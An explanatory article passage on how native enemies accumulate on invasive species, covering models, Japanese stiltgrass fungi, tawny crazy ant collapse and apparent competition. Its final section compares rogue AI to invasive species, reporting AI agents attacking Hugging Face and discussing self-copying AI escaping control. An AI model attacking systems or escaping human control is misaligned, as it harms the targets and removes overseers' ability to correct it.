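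Most of the early improvement could therefore come from some enemy species replacing others, without any species evolving. If a leaf beetle that feeds heavily on a new shrub becomes common while a less effective moth dies out, the average attack rate rises even though neither insect has changed. This could also have happened with the insects on Chinese tallow tree.

The model predicts that places with more varied enemies build up resistance faster. This fits the ecologist Charles Elton's 1958 suggestion that diverse communities are harder to invade. In the model's later stages, the variety of enemies matters much more than their density. Sheppard and colleagues say that evidence for or against this prediction is severely lacking, and they found no studies that tested whether the diversity of herbivores or pathogens is a source of resistance.

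The chart that separates these contributions, the paper's Figure 8, originally had two labels, one for the enemies and one for the invaders, that said "Intraspecific" (within species) instead of "Interspecific" (between species). A correction dated 24 September 2026 fixed the wording and lists no change to the curves. Anyone using the earlier version could conclude that evolution within species accounts for all the effects of variation. The amount of resistance attributed to each kind of variation may also depend on the order in which the researchers added them, since their effects depend on one another.

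### What the model leaves out

The simulation's time units are arbitrary, so they can't be matched to 50 or 200 years. Ecologists would need growth, attack and death rates for a real invader and its enemies to convert the units to years. Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that the results also depend partly on the values chosen. If the enemies' death rate in the example above were 0.6 instead of 0.1, even the best attackers would die out and no recovery would follow. Sheppard and colleagues released the model's code in June 2026, so others can test different values.

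No new types appear during a simulation, whether through mutation, interbreeding or later arrival. The best attackers are there from the start, so the enemies are more likely to succeed eventually than they may be in nature. For example, the model could not produce the longest beaks of Australia's soapberry bugs, which came from interbreeding. It also cannot represent an old enemy that arrives from the invader's native range a century later.

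Very rare types also survive too easily in equations like these. A population can shrink to a millionth of its original density and still recover, whereas a real population that small would probably have died out. Enemies dwindle in the model while the invader is scarce, so a real community could lose the enemies best at attacking the invader before there were enough invaders to feed them.

In this model, attacking faster has no drawback for an enemy. In nature, an insect that gets better at using an invader may get worse at using its old host. Such trade-offs can change the outcome considerably. *Coevolution can reverse predator-prey cycles* describes how predator numbers can peak before those of their prey when attacking well has a drawback. The model also lets invaders evolve only faster growth, not the resistance to attack that Himalayan balsam seems to have evolved in Europe.

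The model also leaves out geography. Every enemy can reach every invader, so the model cannot show an invader spreading ahead of its parasites, as the cane toad does in Australia. Climate stays constant, and the invader has no native plants to compete with. Sheppard and colleagues left competition out because including it would have meant modelling the resources that plants compete for. They expect that competition would produce a similar pattern, and that competition and enemies together would speed up evolution, but they have not modelled either case.

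In the model, any loss to enemies slows the invader's growth, and a lasting loss lowers the density at which its population settles. But some plants, like a weed in a full meadow, produce more seeds than there is room for. Doubling the attack rate could have little or no effect on such a plant, even where the model predicts that its population would halve.

The enemies in the model also eat only the invader. Real native enemies usually have native hosts, which can sustain them while the invader is rare. These hosts could shorten the delay, and an enemy below the persistence threshold may survive on them. But they also reduce the pressure to adapt, since the enemy no longer depends on the invader to survive. Sharing enemies with the invader can also harm the native hosts, a possibility that Noonburg and Byers (2005) modeled in *More Harm Than Good*.

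## Do gathered enemies ever bring an invader down?

Gathered enemies can wipe out local populations of an invader, but ecologists have rarely proved it. The best evidence comes from an ant that disappeared from two sites in Texas after researchers infected it on purpose. Several invasive plants have also declined after gathering enemies, though in each case something else could explain part of the decline.

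Flory and Clay (2013), in *Pathogen accumulation and long-term dynamics of plant invasions*, described two possible outcomes when pathogens build up on an invasive plant. The plant could become sparser and lose ground, helping native species recover, or the pathogens could multiply on it and spread to nearby native plants, making the invasion more harmful. A build-up could also have little effect, as with the weed that loses 30% of its seeds and still fills its meadow.

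An invader can decline because it runs out of food, native competitors return, or it evolves, so finding disease in a shrinking population doesn't show that the disease caused the decline. The most direct test is to add or remove the enemy and then count the invader for several years.

### Stiltgrass and its leaf fungi

Japanese stiltgrass (*Microstegium vimineum*), an annual grass from Asia, forms dense stands in forests in the eastern and midwestern United States. People introduced it by accident in the early 1900s. It became widespread and abundant only in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to Goss, Kendig and colleagues (2020) in *Disease in Invasive Plant Populations*. Nobody reported a fungal pathogen on it until 2001, according to Lane, Kendig and colleagues (2023) in *Fungicide-Mediated Shifts in the Foliar Fungal Community of an Invasive Grass*. Since 2009, plant pathologists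 have found *Bipolaris* fungi in spots on its leaves, and the grass now has epidemics every year.

Stiltgrass went most of a century without a recorded fungal disease, but the first *Bipolaris* outbreaks came only about ten years after it became common. As with black cherry in Europe, the time since it became common is probably a better guide to how fast its enemies responded than the time since it was introduced.

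Researchers tested the effect of the fungi by spraying fungicide on stiltgrass at several sites in Indiana and West Virginia. The sprayed grass grew larger and produced more seed. *Emergence and accumulation of novel pathogens suppress an invasive species* (Stricker, Harmon and colleagues, 2016) suggests that the fungi might hold the grass back over the long term.

However, fungicide also affects fungi other than *Bipolaris*. Lane and colleagues sprayed plots at three sites in Indiana every four weeks and found that spraying changed the whole community of fungi in the leaves. By late August, sprayed leaves had more diverse fungi than unsprayed ones. Changes in other fungi could therefore have caused some of the extra growth in the earlier experiments.

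Losing seeds also doesn't necessarily mean fewer plants the next year. Kendig, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Generalist fungal pathogens can reduce the impacts of an invasive understory grass*, combined field experiments with a mathematical model to forecast longer-term effects. Their results suggest that, without disease, stiltgrass would eventually replace a native grass, Virginia wild rye, partly because dead stiltgrass leaves smother the rye's seedlings. Disease reduced stiltgrass's growth and seed production, so it should compete less strongly and leave less litter. This would help wild rye survive alongside the invader, but it is a forecast, not an observed decline.

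Ecologists did see stiltgrass decline in North Carolina and Georgia. Its populations were expanding between 2009 and 2011, and in 2011 the ecologists noticed leaf spots on several of them. When they returned in 2019, the populations were shrinking. Those with the most disease had shrunk the most and produced the least seed, and native plants appeared to have filled the gaps.

The timing fits disease as the cause, but nobody controlled which populations became infected. *Emerging pathogens in Microstegium-invaded plant communities* (2014) describes a survey of 81 stiltgrass populations in 18 states. Leaf damage was related to factors that affect light and to the number of other plant species, both of which could also affect how well the grass grows. The survey found eight species of *Bipolaris* on stiltgrass, four of which also infected native grasses.

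Stiltgrass can also vanish about as quickly when native plants grow up around it. In a field experiment by Flory, Bauer and colleagues (2017), *Effects of a non-native grass invasion decline over time*, it was abundant at first and suppressed native species. Native herbs then took over the burned plots, and native trees took over the unburned ones. After eight years, the grass was nearly absent from both. Disease may have contributed, but competition alone could have caused the decline. To separate the two, researchers would have to keep some plots free of disease throughout such a decline.

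It is also unclear whether older stiltgrass populations have more disease. Goss and colleagues report that time since invasion was the main predictor of whether a population was infected, but the 2014 account, apparently based on the same survey, reports that a population's age explained neither how common the disease was nor how severe it was. The later analysis may have used better dates or a different measure of infection, but a trend that depends on such choices is weak evidence.

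The researchers also did not know whether the fungi came from Asia with the grass or moved onto it from native grasses. So even if the fungi are now reducing stiltgrass, they may not be native enemies that adapted to it.

### Garlic mustard and giant hogweed

Two other invasive plants have declined more gradually, possibly because of organisms in the soil. In 2021 Bernd Blossey and colleagues reported on garlic mustard in permanent plots they had monitored for years in eastern North America. They estimated that the populations expanded at first, but that growth slowed as they aged and most eventually began to shrink. The researchers suggested negative soil feedback as a possible cause.

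The counts alone do not show what caused the decline. Goss and colleagues mention a powdery mildew that harms garlic mustard in southwestern Ohio, so enemies above ground may have contributed too.

In 2009 Richard Lankau and colleagues reported that older populations of garlic mustard also produce less of the toxins that harm neighbouring plants, possibly because plants in a dense, established stand compete mostly with each other and gain little from making toxins against other species. Iacarella, Mankiewicz and Ricciardi (2015) describe a similar idea, that invaders evolve to compete more strongly with other species at the edge of an invasion than in its older parts. If so, an invader could become less harmful with age without gathering any enemies.

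Giant hogweed, a tall plant from the Caucasus, also covered less ground where it had been present longer. Petr Dostál and colleagues found this in 2013 when they compared 24 Czech grasslands that it had invaded between 11 and 48 years earlier. The grasslands had fewer native species in the first decades after the invasion, but the number tended to recover after about 30 years.

The researchers then grew hogweed in a common garden in soil containing microbes from the different grasslands. In soil with microbes from older invasions, it survived less well and competed less strongly. Unlike the results for dog-strangling vine in Ontario, this suggests that harmful soil organisms had built up over time. The grasslands could still differ in other ways, such as how people used them. Hogweed had also become sparser at the oldest sites but was still growing there.

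### Tawny crazy ants

The tawny crazy ant (*Nylanderia fulva*) comes from South America and has spread through Texas and other parts of the US Gulf Coast. Where it is densest, ant trails several centimetres wide run up most tree trunks, and most native ant species soon disappear. In 2015 researchers described a new parasite of this ant, *Myrmecomorba nylanderiae*. It is a microsporidian, a microbe related to fungi that lives inside its host's cells, and adult workers pass it to the larvae they tend.

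In *Pathogen-mediated natural and manipulated population collapse in an invasive social insect*, LeBrun, Jones and colleagues (2022) tracked 15 local populations over nine years by counting ants in traps. Infected populations shrank by a median of 86% a year. Uninfected ones grew by a median of 11%, though their growth rates varied widely. On average, infected populations went from very high numbers to local extinction in four to seven years. Some of these times are estimates, because the parasite had reached several sites before sampling began. Of the 13 populations that were ever infected, 10 disappeared or became scarce.

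The parasite might have been a symptom of some other problem. For example, infected populations tended to cover more ground, so they may have been older and closer to exhausting their food. LeBrun and colleagues tested this by deliberately infecting two more populations with diseased workers and young collected from another infestation. Crazy ants from different parts of Texas do not fight each other, so the newcomers could mix with the residents.

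The parasite reached its maximum spread at both sites in about 200 days. Ant numbers halved within 11 to 15 months, and the ants had disappeared from the study areas after 2.6 years at one site and 2.0 years at the other. Uninfected populations showed no overall decline over a similar period, and none became scarce.

Only one of these sites, in Austin, provides a clean test. Before the release, researchers had found no sign of the parasite there in 106 nests sampled on 28 occasions over three years. At the other site, a state park in south Texas, some ants trapped before the release turned out to have mild infections, so the parasite may already have been spreading. A single clean test is limited evidence, but its result agrees with the natural infections and is hard to explain as coincidence.

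The deliberate infections probably worked faster because the researchers released diseased ants in several places at once, including 15 at the Austin site. In natural infections, the share of sampling points with the parasite rose by about 30 percentage points a year, so the parasite would take more than three years to spread through a whole site.

Most of the deaths happened in winter. Crazy ants raise almost no young from about September to April, so the workers alive in autumn have to survive roughly seven months. In the laboratory, infected groups collected in autumn or winter took a median of 68 days to shrink to a quarter of their original size, compared with 207 days for uninfected groups. If deaths continued at those rates, about one infected worker in 70 would survive seven months, compared with one uninfected worker in four.

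Field results were similar. Infected populations were typically about 60 times smaller in spring than they had been the previous autumn, then grew 8.6-fold over the summer. That left about 14% of the previous autumn's number, which matches the median fall of 86% a year. However, the laboratory was kept at a constant 26 °C, so workers outdoors may die at a different rate.

In the model by Sheppard and colleagues, enemies run short of food as the invader declines, so they usually hold it at a lower density without eliminating it. The crazy ants lacked this protection because the parasite had spread to nearly every nest before their numbers fell noticeably. Neighbouring nests exchange workers and food, and the ants are genetically very similar, both of which helped the parasite spread.

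University of Texas at Austin's *Destroying Crazy Ant Nest Structure Makes Them Vulnerable to Pathogens* reports that attempts to infect wild crazy ant populations with the parasite often failed, although the method always worked in the laboratory. Later experiments suggested that these attempts failed because natural nests have many chambers. Infected workers moved to the outer chambers and avoided other ants, which kept the parasite away from the larvae.

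The researchers now tear nests apart before releasing infected ants, so that healthy and sick ants have to relocate together. They say this works very reliably. The two collapses therefore show what the parasite does once it is established, but not how often it becomes established without help.

Nobody knows where the parasite came from. Researchers have not recorded it in the ant's native range, but they may have missed it. Its effect on crazy ants is therefore not evidence that a North American enemy adapted to them.

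The crazy ant also survives in the region as a whole. People keep carrying it to new places, where it can spread for years or decades before the parasite arrives.

### Argentine ants

The Argentine ant, which also forms dense populations with many connected nests, has collapsed in much of New Zealand without an obvious cause. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* describes a study by Cooling and colleagues of 150 sites where people had recorded the ant. It had disappeared from 40% of them, with populations lasting between 10 and 18 years. Many of the remaining populations had shrunk from numerous nests over several hectares to one or two.

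One possible explanation is that the ants ate most of their prey. In California, Argentine ants ate more animal food at the front of an invasion than in places they had occupied for longer, which suggests that they use up their prey over time. But they have remained abundant there for decades, so running short of prey can't be enough on its own to destroy a population. It might, though, leave one less able to survive cold weather or disease.

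LeBrun and colleagues note that ecologists have often suspected pathogens in ant collapses like this one. Their results make disease a more plausible cause in New Zealand, but they come from a different ant species and its parasite, so they can't establish what happened there. If a lack of food caused the collapse, Argentine ants that returned after their prey had recovered should thrive for another decade or so, whereas they should fail much sooner if a pathogen had survived at the site in other ants.

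### Parasites of gobies and cane toads

Enemies can gather quickly on an introduced animal without stopping its spread. The round goby, a small bottom-living fish from the Black Sea and Caspian region, reached the Great Lakes around 1990. In 2012 Andrée Gendron and colleagues compared earlier and later samples of gobies from Lake St. Clair. The number of parasite species had roughly doubled in about 15 years, though the gobies still had fewer parasites than competing native fish.

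That is fast compared with goldfish and ide in Britain, in which Guégan and Kennedy found no parasitic worms. But Gendron and colleagues studied infection and did not show that parasites reduced the number of gobies.

Cane toads in Australia can stay ahead of their lungworm indefinitely. In 2010 Ben Phillips and colleagues reported that the worm reached new areas one to three years after the toads. The few toads that start a new population may not carry the worm, and it spreads poorly while toads are scarce. In the tropics the toads have advanced by about 50 km a year, so a two-year delay would leave a strip about 100 km wide free of the worm.

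The lungworm catches up with the toads at any one place within a few years, but toads at the front stay ahead of it for as long as they keep advancing. An enemy could therefore greatly reduce older populations without stopping an invasion, much as crazy ants colonise new places while their older populations collapse.

### Why disease rarely destroys invasive plants

Goss and colleagues found few examples of pathogens regulating invasive plants, even though disease often limits crops. They attribute much of the difference to how uniform crops are. For example, in the 1960s, American seed companies began using a type of corn that saved them the cost of removing the plants' tassels but was susceptible to a fungus. In the warm, wet year of 1970, the fungus destroyed 15% of US corn production.

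Genetically similar crazy ants in closely connected nests are more like those cornfields than like most invasive plants. People have often introduced a plant several times from different places, so its populations can vary in resistance to disease. The plants also grow in more varied conditions, some of which don't suit a pathogen. Dormant seeds in the soil can restore a population after an epidemic, and healthy patches can reseed those that disease has destroyed.

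A disease can persist for years without spreading to most of its host's populations. White campion, a European plant, grows wild across much of North America. Ecologists tracked a fungal disease of its flowers in nearly 500 roadside populations in Virginia from 1989 to 1993. The share with the disease stayed between 16% and 19%. Differences in resistance between plants were an important influence on how the disease spread.

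Severe disease does not always reduce an invader's numbers either. In *Weather and distance to fire refugia limit landscape-level occurrence of fungal disease*, Applestein, Simler-Williamson and Germino (2021) found that more severe fungal disease did not measurably reduce populations of cheatgrass, a Eurasian annual that has spread widely in the western United States. Weather and wildfire limited where the fungus occurred, so it may not have stayed in one place long enough to have much effect.

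Johnsongrass is even harder to reconcile with the idea that an invader fades as it gathers enemies. This relative of cultivated sorghum kept its old pathogens when it reached the United States and has gained new ones there, perhaps because sorghum and corn grow nearby and share diseases with it. Goss and colleagues still describe it as a problematic weed on farms and in natural areas.

### How common are declines?

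No one has a reliable estimate of how often invaders decline or how often enemies are responsible. LeBrun and colleagues call collapses without human intervention rare, but also describe boom-and-bust cycles as widespread. Both could be true if collapses have occurred in many groups of animals and plants but in only a small share of invasions. Ecologists have seen collapses or large declines in nearly every major invasive ant species, though usually only in some places.

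Whether a decline counts as a collapse also depends on the definition. Under one strict definition, a population has collapsed if it falls by at least 90% within ten years and stays low for at least three. Local populations of crazy ants that vanished for good meet this standard, but a stand of hogweed that gradually thins over 48 years does not, even though the native plants around it may benefit.

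Ecologists can mistake ordinary ups and downs for a decline if they measure from the highest count to the lowest one after it. Suppose a population has no trend and its yearly counts are 90, 60, 150, 70 and 110. Measured from its peak to the next low point, it has fallen by 53%, although the last count is higher than the first. Tests have shown that this measure severely exaggerates how often busts happen and how deep they are.

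Reporting adds two opposing biases, and nobody knows which is larger. An invader that collapses spectacularly is more likely to become a published case study than one that stays common for decades. But people may stop counting a pest once it no longer bothers them, so some declines go unrecorded.

People also tend to credit enemies with declines they did not cause. In *Now you See them, Now you don't!*, Simberloff and Gibbons (2004) reviewed crashes of established introduced species and concluded that competitors introduced later probably caused several that appeared spontaneous. They warned against leaving an invader alone in the hope of a crash, unless the species has collapsed repeatedly elsewhere. Even then, the invader may do lasting damage before it crashes.

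The effects of invasions on native species do not suggest that most invaders become harmless with time. *Invasion impacts in terrestrial ecosystems* (Thakur, Gu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 775 studies of invasions on land. Invasive plants reduced native plant diversity more the longer they had been present, while invaders' effects on the physical and chemical properties of soil tended to weaken.

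Neither trend directly measures how common the invaders were. Soil can settle into a new state, or return towards its old one, while an invader remains dense. Native plants can continue to disappear even after the invader stops spreading. So enemies could be reducing some of these invaders while the damage to native diversity still grows. But if enemies usually reduced long-established invaders enough for native plants to recover, as may have happened in the Czech grasslands, the average loss of diversity should shrink with time.

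The pooled studies probably miss many of the most complete collapses, because researchers usually measure an invader's effects where it is still present. More than three-quarters of the studies were also of plants, so they reveal little about how often invasive animals collapse.

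## Can gathering enemies help an invader?

Gathering enemies can help an invader if those enemies harm its competitors more than they harm the invader. Dickie and colleagues argue that this happens with many successful invasive plants. A fast-growing plant feeds large populations of generalist herbivores and pathogens, quickly replaces what it loses to them, and stays dominant. The same enemies attack slower-growing native plants nearby, which cannot recover as fast. Researchers have found some evidence for each step, but rarely for all of them in one invasion.

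When an invader's enemies also attack its neighbours, ecologists call the harm to those neighbours apparent competition, because the species seem to be competing even if they share only an enemy. On California's Channel Islands, for example, feral pigs were a major food source for golden eagles that colonised the islands. The eagles first hunted piglets, then turned to the island fox, which is about the size of a cat and active by day. The eagles had little effect on the number of pigs but nearly wiped out the foxes, according to Scientific American.

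As few as seven eagles could have caused the foxes' decline, according to *Does the Order of Invasive Species Removal Matter?*. In the paper's analysis, removing the pigs before the eagles could also have driven the foxes extinct, because golden eagles hunt other animals when their preferred prey is scarce. So although the pigs fed the eagles, they also drew some attacks away from the foxes.

### Two plants and one enemy

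Dickie and colleagues used a Lotka–Volterra model of a native plant, an invasive plant and enemies that eat both to show how few assumptions the argument needs. The invader grows faster, but the native has a higher carrying capacity, and they don't compete for space or food. When the invader arrives, the native is already living alongside the enemies. Both plants reach their carrying capacities without enemies, but with enemies the native's population falls sharply soon after the invader arrives.

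A standard form of the equations shows why. Once all the populations have settled, the density of each surviving plant is

P = K(1 − aN/r)

As before, K is carrying capacity, r is growth rate, a is attack rate and N is enemy density. Enemies remove the plant at rate aN. If aN is greater than r, the plant dies out, however high K is.

To illustrate with round numbers, suppose the native has a carrying capacity of 1 and a growth rate of 0.25, while the invader has a carrying capacity of 0.5 and a growth rate of 1. The enemies have an attack rate of 0.5 and the same death rate and efficiency as in the earlier example with one invader and one enemy. The table shows where the populations settle for this invader and some variations on it.

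| Situation | Native | Invader | Enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No invader | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Fast-growing invader | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Same invader, but with a carrying capacity of 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Invader that grows no faster than the native | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Fast-growing invader that the enemies do not eat | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The enemies' numbers hold steady only when the two plants' combined density is 0.40, so the native loses whatever density the invader gains. The fast-growing invader can withstand more enemies, and their number rises until they remove the native almost as fast as it can grow, by which point the native's density has fallen by 94%.

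Tolerance can have the same effect as fast growth. A plant may tolerate an attack, for instance, if its remaining leaves photosynthesize more afterward. If the invader grew no faster than the native but lost only a quarter as much from each attack, while feeding the enemies just as well, the populations would settle at the same densities as with the fast-growing invader.

In this example the enemies do not help the invader, whose density is 0.38 with them and 0.50 without them. The invader makes up a larger share of the vegetation only because the native has declined.

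To benefit, the invader must also compete with the native, so that the native's decline leaves it more room. Suppose each native plant takes up 60% as much of the invader's room as another invader would, and vice versa. The native then keeps the invader out if there are no enemies, but if there are, the invader slowly replaces the native altogether. Dickie and colleagues released code that lets users add competition and try other values.

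### Insects in 160 planted communities

Allen, Waller and colleagues (2021), in *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities via rapid growth*, tested several steps of this argument in New Zealand. They planted eight species in each of 160 large pots, drawn from 19 native and 20 introduced species that grow in the country's grasslands. They covered all the pots with mesh cages and established herbivores in half of them. The 20 herbivore species included aphids, caterpillars, weevils and a grasshopper, and 13 of the 20 were introduced.

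The researchers estimated that a herbivore species was more than twice as likely to feed on an introduced plant as on a native one, although the raw figures were closer, at 33% and 24% of possible pairings. The average herbivore species also had 72% more biomass on introduced plants. But the two groups of plants carried similar amounts of herbivores relative to their size, so introduced plants may have had more herbivores because they were bigger.

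Introduced plants produced 31% less biomass in pots with herbivores than in pots without them, while the total biomass of native plants did not change. Even so, introduced plants made up a larger share of each community's biomass than of the species planted in it. Allen and colleagues attribute this mainly to fast growth.

Herbivores seem to have reduced the introduced plants' biomass advantage. On average, introduced plants had 5.7 times as much biomass as native plants when herbivores were absent and 3.8 times as much when they were present. Both ratios are imprecise because the plants varied so much in size. Still, the model predicts the opposite change, because its enemies hold the slow-growing native much further below its carrying capacity than the invader.

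Herbivores reduced the above-ground biomass of both native and introduced plants by about 20%. Below ground, introduced plants lost more than native plants, probably because of the grass grub, a native beetle whose larvae eat roots.

The results also count against the idea that invaders are especially tolerant of herbivores. Allen and colleagues concluded that the native plants may have been more tolerant, which agrees with the studies that Chun and colleagues pooled. The introduced plants could lose a larger share of their growth than the native plants and still outgrow them.

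The researchers estimated how much harm spillover could do by calculating each plant's potential to affect others through shared herbivores. This potential was 14 times higher for introduced plants than for native ones. But the researchers found no evidence that sharing herbivores increased leaf damage on neighbouring plants or reduced their biomass. The experiment lasted about a year, and Allen and colleagues note that indirect harm may build up as an invasion progresses.

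Dickie, Allen and Waller all worked on this experiment, and their 2025 paper cites it as evidence that invaders can dominate despite heavy attack. The experiment supports that step well, but the evidence that shared enemies then harm native plants has to come from other studies.

### Soil fungi that harm the neighbours

Some of that evidence comes from soil fungi. In *Asymmetric sharing of generalist pathogens between exotic and native plants*, Waller, Allen and colleagues (2024) grew native and introduced plants alone and then in 80 communities of eight species. They sequenced DNA from the communities' roots to identify fungi that were probably pathogens.

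*Asymmetric pathogen spillover favors exotic plants over natives* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, reported that introduced plants did worse than native ones when each species grew alone in soil it had already occupied. In mixed communities they outperformed the natives, even though generalist pathogens made up a larger share of the introduced plants' fungi. Growing an invader alone can therefore suggest that soil pathogens are holding it back when they may be helping it against its neighbours.

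Waller and colleagues found that native plants competed less well where native and introduced plants shared a larger proportion of their pathogens. Spillover would produce this correlation, but so might vigorous introduced plants that both spread more fungi and take more light and water from the natives. The researchers also classified the fungi with a database of known pathogens, which does not show that each one harmed the plants in the experiment.

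*Exotic invasive plant accumulates native soil pathogens which inhibit native plants* (Mangla, Inderjit and Callaway, 2008) tested the harm more directly, using Siam weed (*Chromolaena odorata*), a tropical invader. The researchers collected soil in India's Western Ghats from under the weed and from under native plants at least 20 metres away from it. Soil from under the weed contained more than 25 times as many spores of a native generalist *Fusarium* fungus. Native and long-established plants grew poorly in this soil, but the effect disappeared when the researchers sterilised the soil.

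Sterilising soil kills many organisms besides *Fusarium*, so this result alone does not identify the cause. The researchers therefore took liquid that had leached from the weed's roots and added it to soil the weed had not invaded. The number of *Fusarium* spores rose more than tenfold, and the soil became more harmful to other plants. Activated carbon, which absorbs many chemicals, weakened the liquid's effect on the spores. That suggests the weed stimulates the fungus chemically, although the liquid may also have affected other soil organisms or the plants themselves.

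Inderjit told Down To Earth that the fungi produce toxins that harm native plants more than the weed, because the fungi are not adapted to the weed. If so, the weed benefits for a different reason from the invader in the two-plant model. The weed's root chemicals promote an enemy of its neighbours, and the weed may not need to grow fast or tolerate much damage.

Horseweed (*Conyza canadensis*) may also build up harmful fungi without suffering much from them. Researchers sampled 17 populations in its native North America and 17 in Eurasia and the Middle East, where people have introduced it. *Eco-evolutionary shifts in interactions* reports that horseweed in the introduced range had more kinds of suspected pathogen, and a higher ratio of these fungi in the soil around its roots to those inside them. Plants with a higher ratio were also larger in the introduced range, but there was no such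 link in the native range.

The researchers then grew plants from both ranges in North American soil in a glasshouse. Plants from the introduced range again built up more suspected pathogens around their roots. Yet when the researchers grew seedlings from the same populations in this soil, the soil organisms suppressed them less. Because all the plants started in the same soil, the difference probably reflects evolution or the founders' traits. The plants' advantage looks more like resistance than tolerance, since the fungi seem to have stayed mostly outside the roots.

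Lekberg (2026), in *A global invasion and divergence in plant-pathogen interactions*, says that researchers are still testing whether the fungi harm horseweed's neighbours.

### Harm to wild populations

The idea that invaders build up local soil pathogens began with European beachgrass on California's dunes. In 2006, ecologists proposed that the grass accumulates generalist pathogens that harm native plants more than they harm the grass. *Above–belowground interactions govern the course and impact of biological invasions* describes the evidence for this hypothesis as scarce and gives Siam weed as a possible case.

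Beachgrass does harm a native plant indirectly, but through mice. At Point Reyes in California, the grass gives cover to mice that snip off the fruit stalks of Tidestrom's lupine, an endangered plant, and carry them to their nests. The two plants do not compete directly, according to *Trojan Horse attack on native lupine* (2010). Dangremond, Pardini and Knight found in *Apparent competition with an invasive plant* (2010) that the grass's indirect effect significantly reduced the lupine's population growth and its chances of persisting.

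This is stronger evidence of harm than reduced growth in potted plants, because it concerns the survival of a wild population. But the mice could cause this harm without being enemies of the grass, so the case does not show that gathering enemies helps an invader. Much of the evidence from temperate forests has the same problem. *White-tailed deer browse on an invasive shrub with extended leaf phenology* cites several studies in which introduced shrubs sheltered rodents that ate native seeds, but only one in which an invader harmed native plants by feeding a shared enemy. In that study, the fruits of Amur honeysuckle increased the harm that rodents did to native plant diversity.

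On a much larger scale, a plant pathogen appears to have helped introduced grasses take over much of California, according to Oregon State University, whose researchers worked on the study. *Interaction of plant pathogens, invasive annual grasses, and grazing* (Malmstrom, 2007) also discusses pathogens as possibly benefiting the invaders. But the takeover happened long before anyone could run an experiment on it, and more recent work still describes the role of disease as a hypothesis.

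### When shared enemies hold an invader back

Many ecologists expect the opposite, that native enemies will restrain an invader, and the two-plant model allows for this too. In the example, the native plant alone supports enough enemies to remove plants at a rate of 0.15. A newcomer with a maximum growth rate below 0.15 could never establish, so the enemies would protect the native from it.

Which plant loses more also depends on how easily each becomes infected. Cheatgrass and squirreltail, a grass native to the western United States, share a seed-killing fungus called black fingers of death. In *Despite spillover, a shared pathogen promotes native plant persistence*, Mordecai modeled both populations using field data from Utah and found that the fungus helps squirreltail persist, even though cheatgrass tolerates the fungus better and passes it to squirreltail.

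Yet according to the model, the fungus most likely helps squirreltail and harms cheatgrass, though both effects are weak. Squirreltail is much less susceptible to infection, and its adults live for years, so losing some seeds matters less. The simple two-plant example would not show this result because it uses the same attack rate for both plants and ignores their life cycles.

Native plants can also respond differently to the same enemy. Kendig, Svahnström and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging fungal pathogen of an invasive grass*, grew three native grasses with different densities of Japanese stiltgrass and sprayed half the pots with spores of a *Bipolaris* fungus. Without competition, one native grass grew larger after spraying, one grew smaller and one did not change. Spraying did not affect how strongly stiltgrass competed with any of them.

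The grass that shrank was Virginia wild rye. Earlier modelling had suggested that disease might help this species by weakening stiltgrass, but in this experiment the fungus did not measurably reduce stiltgrass growth, so it harmed wild rye without bringing the expected benefit. The experiment had only four pots for each combination of treatments. The infections were also mild, with spots on only about 8% of stiltgrass leaves at low density, so a severe outbreak could have a different effect.

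The breadth of an enemy's diet also matters. An enemy that attacks only the invader cannot spill over onto native species, while one that eats almost everything may spread the harm thinly over many of them. Dickie and colleagues suggest that enemies with somewhat narrower diets may have stronger indirect effects, and that natives closely related to the invader face the greatest risk.

It may also matter whether the enemies are native or introduced. Allen and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis, mostly of vertebrate herbivore studies, in which native generalists suppressed introduced plants, while introduced generalists reduced native plants and helped introduced ones. Their own experiment did not find this difference, since both native and introduced invertebrates had more biomass on the introduced plants.

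An invader must also become common before it can support many extra enemies. In the table above, the invader with a carrying capacity of 0.05 reduces the native's density by only about a tenth. Low density can also make an invader more vulnerable to enemies, because a limited number of insects can strip a few plants but not a dense stand.

Alligator weed, a South American invader, seems to be vulnerable in this way. When researchers kept native herbivores away from it, the plant produced longer shoots and more biomass. Where herbivores could reach it, it lost up to 25% of its leaves. *Invasive plant Alternanthera philoxeroides suffers more severe herbivory pressure than native competitors* cites earlier studies in which native generalists could limit an introduced plant's spread only while it was sparse.

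The same generalists could therefore slow an invader at first and help it later, once it is dense enough to support large numbers of them. Dickie and colleagues expect the indirect harm to native plants to grow over time as the invader spreads and gathers more enemies. But fast growth does not always protect an invader, since infected crazy ant populations died out even though they multiplied more than eightfold each summer.

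## Would defenders adapt to rogue AI as native enemies adapt to invaders?

Defenders could probably adapt to rogue AI much faster than native enemies adapt to invaders, because people can plan and share what they learn. But native enemies feed on an invader, so they tend to multiply as it does, while the number of defenders wouldn't automatically grow as rogue AI spread. Writers who compare AI with invasive species have mostly warned that an escape would be hard to reverse, and have said less about whether defenders would catch up.

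### Who makes the comparison

AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. In *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, Billy Perrigo (2026) suggested that the attack could foreshadow an AI escape, and that invasive species could help people understand the risks.

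Oliver Sourbut, who mainly writes about AI and computer science, drew a similar lesson from a trip to Australia. Sourbut listed introduced species seen there and noted that nobody had brought any of them back under control. A single accidental release of AI that could copy itself, even if it needed some human help, might be just as hard to undo.

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI*, a paper in PNAS about AI that can undergo Darwinian evolution. For this to happen, copies of an AI must inherit differences that affect how often they are copied in turn. In the abstract, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Rogue AI that copied itself would be an ecosystem scenario.

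Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will favour whatever escapes it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the examples of bacteria that resist antibiotics and pests that resist pesticides. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* covers the same paper but mentions invasive species only in its headline.

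Comparing rogue AI to an invading species, rather than to antibiotic-resistant bacteria, raises the possibility that defenders catch up. A native enemy can adapt to an invader, but an antibiotic can't adapt when bacteria become resistant to it.

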